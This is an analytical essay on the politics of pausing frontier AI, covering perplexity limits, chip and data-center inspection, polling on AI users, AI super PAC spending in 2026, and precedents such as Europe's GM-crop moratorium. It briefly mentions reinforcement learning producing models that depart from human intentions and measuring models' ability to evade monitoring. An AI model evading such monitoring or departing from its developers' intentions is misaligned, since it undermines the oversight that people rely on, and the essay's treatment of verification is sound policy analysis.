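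Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and receive rewards for success. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

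OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have missed most of the company's progress until late 2025. It would restrict more today, because pretraining has recently begun to improve quickly again.

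Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but might miss a subtler one. Even without cheating, perplexity is hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into pieces differently and test on different data.

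A third drawback is that limiting pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan would also track general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

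Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit. They accept that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the limit and could advance very quickly once it ended. But they argue that the limit is worthwhile unless that rapid progress does more harm than the extra time does good. They would also prefer to limit research on training methods, and they want an outside body to judge compliance.

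That seems right for an agreement among companies, which can improve an imperfect limit over time, but the approach is less promising for a mass campaign. Strontium-90 was an obscure quantity too, but parents knew that less of it in milk was better. Few people would march for a higher loss score, so campaigners would have to demand a halt and leave the measurement to negotiators, as test-ban marchers left seismology to the scientists in Geneva.

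### Inspecting chips and data centers

In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime." Most verification proposals try to avoid this by monitoring AI chips instead of people. A few firms make the most advanced chips, so governments could record where each one goes. Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centers, and chips can carry a mechanism that reports their location.

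The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 a way to check what the chips are doing. They would save occasional snapshots of the model in training, and the developer would record the data and methods it used. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training and see whether they got the same snapshots. If a developer had hidden a larger run, the records would not account for all the work its chips had done.

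These methods work best when the forbidden training runs are very large. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would need about 32,000 of them and some 45 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ would need about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary data centers. Newer chips reduce both numbers. Better algorithms shrink the runs that matter toward a size at which they look innocent, which is the same difficulty that weak tremors caused in 1958.

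McCandlish's disclosure alarmed some people who had counted on this approach. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had spoken of most models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Even so, a treaty would probably need to cover much smaller clusters than governments had expected.

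Inspectors also cannot use power meters or satellites to distinguish much of reinforcement learning from serving paying customers, because the model generates answers in both cases. Chips that companies already own may lack any mechanism for recording the computations they run.

Inspectors inside the companies could fill many of these gaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents, with outside evaluators verifying the figures. If a company kept a promise to stop training stronger models, the division of its computing power should visibly change.

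METR's work at Anthropic is an early trial of this kind of inspection. When Anthropic removed confidential information from METR's report, METR could still disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a similar arrangement, in which inspectors would see enough to judge compliance without passing secrets to a rival. But Anthropic invited METR in, and a verified pause would require the same access at every frontier developer, including those that don't want inspectors.

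## Do AI's everyday benefits weaken support for a pause?

More than a billion people use AI, whereas nuclear weapons had no everyday use for voters. The heaviest users of AI are less willing to restrict it than people who never use it, which is a problem for pause campaigns. The problem is limited, because most users still want more regulation and a pause on frontier development could let them keep every product they have now. Everyday benefits are a much greater obstacle to banning existing AI than to pausing frontier development.

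### What nuclear technology offered voters

Many voters thought nuclear weapons benefited them. They believed the weapons deterred a Soviet attack, so they felt that giving any up would make them less safe. Weapons plants and missile bases also provided jobs in places with few other large employers.

Governments promoted civilian nuclear technology for its benefits, too. President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953 promised uses in medicine, farming and electricity, and the next year Lewis Strauss predicted power "too cheap to meter." The test ban did not restrict reactors or nuclear medicine. It did hamper Project Plowshare, the Atomic Energy Commission's plan to dig harbors and canals with nuclear explosions, because such blasts cause fallout. But none of the canals had been dug, so few voters felt the loss.

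### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or spread thinly across the public. Wilson first explored the idea in *Political Organizations* and developed it in a 1980 book on regulatory agencies, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. A small group with a lot at stake has good reason to organize, while people who each stand to gain or lose a little usually don't bother. This produces four kinds of politics, which *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* illustrates with one case each:

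- Client politics has concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, as with federal spending on rivers and harbors. The beneficiaries lobby and few others notice.
- Interest-group politics has concentrated benefits and concentrated costs, as in telecommunications, where organized groups fight each other.
- Entrepreneurial politics has diffuse benefits and concentrated costs, as when Congress closes a loophole. The losers fight hard, so the policy needs someone to rouse the public, often after a scandal or disaster.
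- Majoritarian politics has diffuse benefits and diffuse costs, as with increases in welfare. The outcome depends largely on whether most voters think the policy is worth its price.

The nuclear and AI proposals fit this scheme as follows.

| Proposal | Who gains | Who pays | Kind of politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test ban | Everyone exposed to fallout | Weapons laboratories and the military | Entrepreneurial |
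| Nuclear Freeze | Everyone at risk from a nuclear war | Defense contractors and their workers; voters who felt safer with new weapons | Mostly entrepreneurial |
| Pause on frontier AI | Everyone at risk from more capable AI | AI companies and investors now; the public later, through delayed benefits | Mostly entrepreneurial |
| Ban on existing chatbots | People whom chatbots harm or threaten | AI companies and every user, immediately | Majoritarian, with a strong industry lobby |

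A pause is therefore more like the Freeze than the contrast between warheads and chatbots suggests. The Freeze also required the public to give up something diffuse, a feeling of security, and 60 percent of those who voted on it in 1982 supported it. A ban on chatbots would be much harder to win, because millions of people would immediately have a reason to object. A carelessly drafted pause could become such a ban, and the Sanders-Casar bill's list of forbidden abilities creates that risk.

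### What people get from AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. It found that 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Daily users made up 24 percent of adults. The most common use was searching for information, at 42 percent. Among employed adults, 38 percent used chatbots for work. One adult in five had sought medical advice from a chatbot, and one in ten had sought emotional support.

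People mostly value chatbots for convenience. Thirty percent of adults, or about three in five users, told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity. Only 8 percent, or about one in six users, said chatbots made them happier.

AI use has continued to spread since then. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of 5,154 adults surveyed in July and August 2026 had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024. Some had little choice, since 31 percent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

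### Do heavy users oppose a pause?

The most direct evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults in fall 2025. Nearly two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Respondents could support several policies. An immediate pause was the second most popular policy among people who had never used AI and among those who had used it once or twice. It was not in the top three for monthly, weekly or daily users, who preferred various kinds of regulation. Among daily users, 39 percent supported unrestricted development.

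This shows that users prefer other policies to a pause, not that most of them oppose one. The whole sample supported a pause by a wide margin, yet it wasn't among their top three policies either. Two of the policies that daily users ranked above a pause were strict: heavily regulated development, and regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, where companies must prove a product is safe before selling it.

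Other surveys find a larger divide, though on different questions. Morning Consult polled 1,501 adults in May 2026 for the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). The 18 percent who used AI several times a day differed from all adults by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. About two-thirds of these frequent users supported a local data center, compared with 34 percent of all adults. They trusted the head of an AI company over their member of Congress to judge AI regulation, by 44 percent to 34, while the general public favored their member of Congress by 34 percent to 26. There were only about 270 frequent users in the poll, but the resulting margin of error of roughly 6 points is too small to explain gaps of 20 to 40 points.

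The Washington AI Network and the Future of Life Institute both report that frequent users are more favorable to AI. Their agreement is fairly convincing because they have opposite interests. AI companies helped sponsor the gala where the Network presented these results, while the Institute campaigns against superintelligence. Similarly, in an Economist poll by YouGov (2026), 62 percent of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47 percent of all adults.

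It is less clear that using AI causes the difference. People who already like a technology are more likely to take it up, and *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) warns that a one-time survey cannot separate this from any effect of use on attitudes. Adjusting for background helps only a little. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) controlled for age, gender, religiosity and politics and still found that people who used AI more were more opposed to banning systems that have experiences of their own, but none of those factors measures how much someone liked technology to begin with. A better test would give AI tools to randomly chosen non-users for several months, then compare their views on a pause with those of similar people who did not get the tools.

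Trends over time offer rough evidence that using AI does not make people much more favorable to it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that views had soured as use rose. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who were angry about AI grew from 19 to 30 percent in under two years, while the share who had used it rose by 22 points. Gallup (2026) found that opinion had cooled most among young adults. Pew found that young adults used AI more than older adults but were also more pessimistic about it. Forty-eight percent of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and over.

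These trends do not rule out an effect of use, since bad news about AI could have hidden it, but they suggest that any such effect is weaker than whatever else is turning people against AI. The Rutgers survey also found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, nearly the same as the 50 percent of all adults.

Knowledge of AI may affect support for a pause more than use does. The Future of Life Institute tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 71 percent wanted developers never to build AI as good as human experts, or to build it only after confirming it was safe, compared with 45 percent of low scorers. Frequent use does not seem to provide this knowledge. Daily users in the Rutgers survey were far more likely than others to say they understood AI, but averaged 49 percent on a test of AI facts, compared with 48 percent for all respondents. Campaigners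 might therefore win over some users by telling them more about what the systems can do.

Trust in AI companies could also start to help the campaigners. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning AI. Since September 2026, several of those companies' leaders have wanted to slow down themselves. Heavy users who trust them might now accept pacing more readily, though probably not a pause, which Amodei opposes.

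### Do users resist rules?

Most AI users want more regulation of AI. In a spring poll of 1,099 adults, 75 percent wanted more regulation (YouGov, 2026). Sixty-six percent of respondents used AI, 26 percent never did, and 8 percent were unsure. Even if everyone in the last two groups wanted more regulation, they would make up only 34 percent of respondents. The remaining 41 percent must have been users, which means at least three in five users wanted more regulation.

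The same reasoning applies to data centers, which AI products depend on. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults used AI at least monthly and that 62 percent opposed building more data centers. At least 35 percent of adults, almost half of all monthly users, must therefore do both. They may not connect the AI products they use with data centers, but they do not support everything that would improve those products.

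The history of car regulation shows where this tolerance might end. Most American households owned a car in 1966, when Congress gave federal officials the power to set safety standards for new cars, and no senator voted against it. Regulators later required many 1974 models to have a device that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement within the year. Drivers accepted rules about what manufacturers could build much more easily than a rule that affected them whenever they started the car.

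Social media users have reacted similarly. In a 2023 Pew survey, 81 percent of US adults wanted platforms to get parents' consent before minors opened accounts, although most adults used social media themselves. That rule would affect adults very little. By early 2025, only about a third of Americans supported a ban on TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, and users were far more opposed than non-users.

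A pause on training new models resembles the 1966 car law because it restricts manufacturers but not the products people already use. People generally mind losing something they have more than missing out on an equal gain. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Those users were attached to the old model and did not want the newer one, so a pause would have suited them.

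Dependence could still make a pause harder to win. Workers whose employers expect AI to take over more tasks each year may come to count on the next model, and a rumor that the government is "turning off AI" could spread faster than the details of a bill. The strongest attachments are still uncommon, since only 4 percent of adults told Pew that they used chatbots for companionship. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that many of these users said their AI companions gave them comfort and confidence, but a majority of them expected AI to deepen loneliness and social isolation.

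### The cost of delay

The public expects AI to do more than save time. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to build AI as capable as human experts, and 70 percent said the same of faster economic growth. These hopes don't necessarily make people want AI built quickly, since 56 percent of the same sample opposed ever building such systems or opposed building them until developers could show they were safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

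A pause could still delay very large benefits. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a one-year pause delayed that by a full year, about a million more people would die of cancer. If better AI would also raise US growth by one percentage point a year, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 1 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, a loss of roughly $900 per person every year.

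Someone who takes extinction seriously can accept these losses. With 8 billion people alive, a pause that causes a million deaths still saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. This calculation will persuade few people who think the danger is imaginary, but it means people can support a pause without denying that AI could improve medicine.

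A one-year pause would probably delay cures by less than a year. Researchers could keep using existing models, and where promising drugs are already waiting for trials, finding more of them a year later would make little difference. But a much more capable system might also speed up the trials, and a pause would delay that too.

People are also more hopeful about AI in some of the countries that a worldwide pause would have to include. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that Southeast Asia is consistently the most optimistic region. Campaigners there would have to ask people to give up what they see as larger benefits.

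The benefits that a pause would delay have no organized constituency in the United States so far, because nobody knows whose cure would come late. That could change if a company said that a pause had stopped its work on a treatment for a particular disease. People with that disease would have a strong reason to fight the pause, and the public would sympathize with them. In the late 1980s, a small number of AIDS activists pushed the Food and Drug Administration into giving patients earlier access to experimental drugs.

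## Is the AI industry a stronger opponent than defense contractors were?

The AI industry is probably a stronger opponent than defense contractors were, mainly because far more of the US economy depends on it. However, the industry does not seem better at winning elections. AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates, spent about $79 million on the 2026 congressional races, and their side lost most of the close ones. AI companies also oppose each other in politics, which contractors rarely did, although neither camp wants a pause.

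### How contractors defended their weapons

A company that built nuclear bombers or missiles had one customer, the US government. In *The Iron Triangle* (1981), Gordon Adams studied eight large contractors and described a closed relationship between the companies, the Pentagon and the congressional committees that approved its budget. The companies donated to political campaigns, kept offices in Washington and hired people who knew their customer. Nearly 2,000 people moved between the eight companies and the Defense Department or NASA during the 1970s. Because the military usually wanted the weapon as much as the manufacturer did, a contractor facing opposition already had allies inside the government.

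Rockwell International, the main contractor for the B-1 bomber, had subcontractors and suppliers in 48 states, so almost every senator had constituents who earned money from the plane. When critics attacked the bomber's cost in the 1970s, Rockwell urged its employees, shareholders and suppliers to write to Congress. The American Friends Service Committee and Clergy and Laity Concerned, both of which later backed the Freeze, led a national campaign against the bomber.

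President Jimmy Carter canceled production of the B-1 bomber in June 1977, despite the jobs it supported in 48 states. But the government kept paying Rockwell to test the prototypes, and in October 1981 President Reagan ordered 100 planes of a revised design. Rockwell's network could not save production under a president who opposed the bomber, but it probably helped the project survive until Reagan took office.

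Political scientists have tested whether local contracts influenced votes in Congress. James Lindsay's 1990 study of votes on strategic weapons found that members' general policy views predicted their votes much better than local economic benefits did. Richard Fleisher's 1985 study of Senate votes on the B-1 also found that ideology mattered more. James McCormick's study from the same year found that ideology strongly predicted House votes on the Freeze. These studies may understate the contractors' influence, because much of the bargaining took place in committees before any recorded vote, and because nearly every state had subcontracts, which left little difference between states to measure. Still, they suggest that the Freeze lost votes in Congress mainly because members disagreed with it.

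Contractors could also survive losing a program. Instead of building the B-1, Carter chose to put cruise missiles on older bombers, and Boeing won the contract to build the missiles. Rockwell, the B-1's contractor, was also building the space shuttle for NASA. A government that wanted to end one weapon could reduce the company's losses by buying something else from it.

### What AI companies could lose

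AI companies have much more money at stake than defense contractors did. In early 2026, Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Most of this roughly $500 billion was for data centers and their equipment. The Reagan administration planned to spend $20.5 billion on all 100 B-1 bombers, or a little over $70 billion in today's money, spread over several years.

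Many Americans also have savings in these companies. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made up roughly a quarter of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies that many retirement funds follow. The five companies have other businesses, so only part of that value depends on AI. But if a pause cut their share prices by 20 percent, the index would fall by about 5 percent even if no other share prices changed.

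Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day. Investors who pay that much are counting on enormous growth, presumably much of it from future models.

Companies could keep selling their current models during a pause, but those models would probably earn less over time. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones. Even if a pause stopped every developer from going beyond today's frontier, those behind could still catch up to it and compete on price. No single government buyer could replace the lost revenue with another contract, whereas the government could do so for Rockwell.

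AI companies are weaker than defense contractors were in one respect, local support. A bomber factory employed thousands of people who lived nearby and voted, so Rockwell could present a cut to its bomber program as a loss to a congressional district. A data center needs few workers once it opens, and local residents often protest against it.

### Who spent money in 2026

The industry's main political network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state rules. *Leading the Future*, from Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed, reports that the network raised $80.8 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. One arm of the network supports Democrats and another supports Republicans.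 The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races in all.

Meta set up its own political groups. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported in February that the company had put $45 million into fighting state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two super PACs, one for each party. That $110 million is more than all the AI super PACs spent on races for Congress. These were budgets, not final spending, but they show that counting only congressional races can leave out much of the industry's political money.

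The rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its party arms. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, said by the end of June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million. Much less than $80 million went directly into elections. By December 1 the Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*) and the Republican arm $7.9 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*).

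Anthropic's influence on those elections is hard to trace. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit Public First Action from spending its donation on elections. But Amodei personally gave the super PAC network $1 million, and Citation Needed's *Public First* lists several large gifts from Anthropic employees. Public First Action supplied about four-fifths of the money the two party arms had raised by the end of September, and it does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out the irony, since the group wants AI companies to be more open.

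News reports often combine AI election spending with that of the cryptocurrency industry, which was much larger. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the two industries' total at $250 million. Crypto spent $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, uses White's tracker and reports $79 million in AI spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future and Public First account for about $64 million of that.

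### Which candidates won

AI groups spent more on the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District than on any other race. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and who thought the group knew it had not caused Bores's loss.

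The trackers and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, give these figures for some of the main races:

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); $15 million for Bores (Public First) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham, Republican (Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
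| North Carolina 4th District, Democratic primary | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee (Public First) | Foushee won |
| Illinois 2nd District, Democratic primary | $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. (Leading the Future) | Jackson lost |
| New York 15th District | $1.1 million for Ritchie Torres, Democrat (Leading the Future) | Torres won |
| Michigan, Senate | About $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican (Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group) | Rogers lost |
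| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary (Public First) | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican (Public First) | Evans lost |

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs, and only Jackson had lost, according to a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Every candidate Public First had backed except Bores had also won.

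Groups can easily achieve such records by supporting favorites. The crypto network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modeled itself, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

The day after the November election, White counted 12 competitive races with known results in which AI or crypto groups had spent money. The groups had backed the losing side in nine of them, and had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. But crypto groups had spent more than $64 million of the losing total on one race, the Ohio Senate election, which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won. Excluding Ohio, the groups spent more on winning sides than on losing ones.

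Counted alone, the AI spending that White identifies in those 12 races still went mostly to the losing side, by about $7.6 million to $2.5 million. These totals include some primary spending, and more than half of the $7.6 million went to Graham. They also combine spending by groups with opposite aims. In North Carolina's 1st District, for example, Leading the Future supported Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. In the general election, the Guardrails Alliance, a group of technology workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against Buckhout, who lost.

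Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," although the candidate it spent the most on had lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

### What the losses prove

The losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and in November Democrats won one of their largest victories in decades, so many of the Republicans it backed in close races would probably have lost anyway. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

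The groups' choice of races is stronger evidence of AI's unpopularity. The two main networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The industry observers he interviewed thought the groups had realized how much the public disliked AI. That seems plausible, since an industry confident of its popularity would have had good reason to spend in the races that decided control of Congress. But a lobby also has good reason to spend on safe seats, because the winners will be in office for years and may remember who helped them.

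AI companies and executives also gave directly to politicians who were in no danger of losing. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. The donors can reasonably expect a meeting when Congress writes an AI law, which could be worth far more to them than winning a Senate race. The crypto industry's experience supports this. It spent heavily on candidates from both parties in 2024, and Congress passed a major law on digital currencies the next year.

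Fear of a super PAC can also influence politicians it never targets. A member of Congress who saw Leading the Future spend $8.2 million against Bores might quietly drop an AI bill, and election results would not show that decision. The threat weakens when targeted candidates win. White thinks Fairshake lost much of its power over Congress when Brown won in Ohio. In Utah, the White House pressed the Republican Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill, and he later won a state Senate race while attacking AI money.

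The industry's most important source of power may be its investment in the economy, rather than its donations. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments give business special attention because they depend on it to invest and create jobs. Officials will avoid a policy they think would cause a recession even if nobody lobbies them. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend roughly $500 billion in 2026, equal to about 1.6 percent of the US economy. If a pause halved that spending, the direct loss would be at most about 0.8 percent of a year's output, and probably less, because the companies build some data centers abroad and buy much of the equipment from foreign suppliers. That would hurt in an economy that usually grows by 2 or 3 percent a year, and a fall in the stock market could make it worse.

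This argument is likely to matter to the Trump administration. Rouhandeh (2026) writes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that the administration has bet its economic platform on the AI industry. But economic fears did not stop local voters from opposing data centers in November. Hashim reports that the morning after the vote, Goldman Sachs warned investors of temporary halts that could affect about 45 percent of the planned US expansion. It is also uncertain how much a pause would reduce investment, since companies would still need data centers to run the models they already sell.

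### A divided industry

Defense contractors competed for work, and Boeing gained when Carter canceled Rockwell's B-1 bomber. But nearly all of them benefited from a larger weapons budget, so they had little reason to help protesters. A politician who opposed the B-1 could not expect a rival manufacturer to pay for television advertisements. In 2026, by contrast, Public First spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him. Fortune (2026) reported in June that this was the only race so far in which the AI industry's two camps had fought directly.

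Since company leaders called for pacing in September, opponents of regulation have also found it harder to speak for the whole industry. A skeptical member of Congress can now quote Amodei against Andreessen. Even donors to the Leading the Future network no longer agree on everything. Brockman, whose money helped start it, joined Altman in November in proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

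This split has helped pause campaigners less than it has helped supporters of milder rules. Public First Action wants safety measures, transparency and stronger oversight, and Amodei opposes a pause. If Congress seriously considered halting frontier development, the two camps might well join forces against it. It will be clearer whether the split can help pause campaigners when one of them runs for Congress and needs the kind of money Bores received.

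## When have campaigns got governments to restrain a private industry?

Campaigns have helped get governments to restrain several private industries, including those behind genetically modified crops, ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear power and tobacco. The European Union (EU) stopped approving new modified crops about three years after the first shipments arrived, but the campaign against smoking took half a century. These cases are closer to AI than weapons are, because companies with paying customers made the products and fought restrictions on them. But in most of the cases an alternative product was available and a government could protect its own people by acting alone, and neither is fully true of an AI pause.

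### Modified crops in Europe

In 1996 the American company Monsanto introduced a genetically modified soybean that survives the weedkiller Roundup, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Shoppers gained little from it. Mohorčich (2018) points out in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* that most modified crops slightly cut costs or raise yields, which consumers hardly notice.

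Activists had criticized genetic modification since the 1980s without attracting much attention. Genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996. In March of that year, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Europeans had learned from mad cow disease that officials could be wrong about food, although neither event had anything to do with the safety of modified crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece, but barely changed in the Netherlands.

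Supermarkets gave in to campaigns against genetically modified food before most governments did. In March 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland promised to remove modified ingredients from its own-label food by May. Its founder, Walker, recalls in *We really were Doing It Right on GM food* (2019) that Monsanto and American soybean growers insisted that nobody could keep modified and unmodified soybeans apart. Iceland's technical manager said the same at first. But according to FWi's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998), the chain found suppliers, mainly in the United States, who agreed to separate the beans.

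Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's later followed. As they did so, the chair of the government's advisory committee on novel foods told members of Parliament that a moratorium would achieve nothing (The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods*). Tesco, the largest chain, had given in by late April 1999, after one in four customers surveyed said they wanted modified products removed (FWi's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999)). According to Walker, even the caterers at Monsanto's staff canteen in Britain stopped serving modified food.

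One in four is a minority, and The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets* reports that only a small percentage of Marks & Spencer's customers had asked for the change. A minority was enough because even fewer customers wanted modified food, and ordinary soya was available. Mohorčich adds that mergers had left Europe with a few large chains that competed fiercely on quality. These chains were afraid of losing shoppers and powerful enough to dictate to suppliers. The sociologist Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that industry structure was a primary reason the European campaign was so effective.

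Campaigners also worked through the EU's approval system, in which national governments could object to each application. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave sympathetic regulators scientific papers to base their objections on, and by 1998 approvals had stopped. In June 1999 five governments, including France's, said they would block new approvals.

The EU never formally declared a moratorium, and it denied that one existed when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. A WTO panel found that the moratorium had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delays, according to the US trade representative's summary of the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel also found that several countries' own bans were not based on proper risk assessments.

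Losing the case did not undo the campaign's success in Europe. By 2018 farmers there could legally grow only one modified crop, a type of corn. But the campaign did not stop the technology elsewhere. The worldwide area of modified crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 185 million in 2016. Even in Britain, most supermarket chains, including Iceland, allowed modified animal feed because separating it had become too expensive.

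Europe has since relaxed its position. Under rules adopted on June 17, 2026, some gene-edited plants will follow a simplified path to market (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). Plants that tolerate weedkiller, like Monsanto's soybean, cannot use that path (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*).

### CFCs and the ozone layer

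Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the gases in most refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

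Environmental groups publicized the calculation, and shoppers began to avoid spray cans. In 1977, before any treaty existed, the US government announced that it would ban CFCs in most aerosols. Manufacturers could fairly easily switch to other propellants or to pumps. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and foam was harder, and for several years governments did little about those uses.

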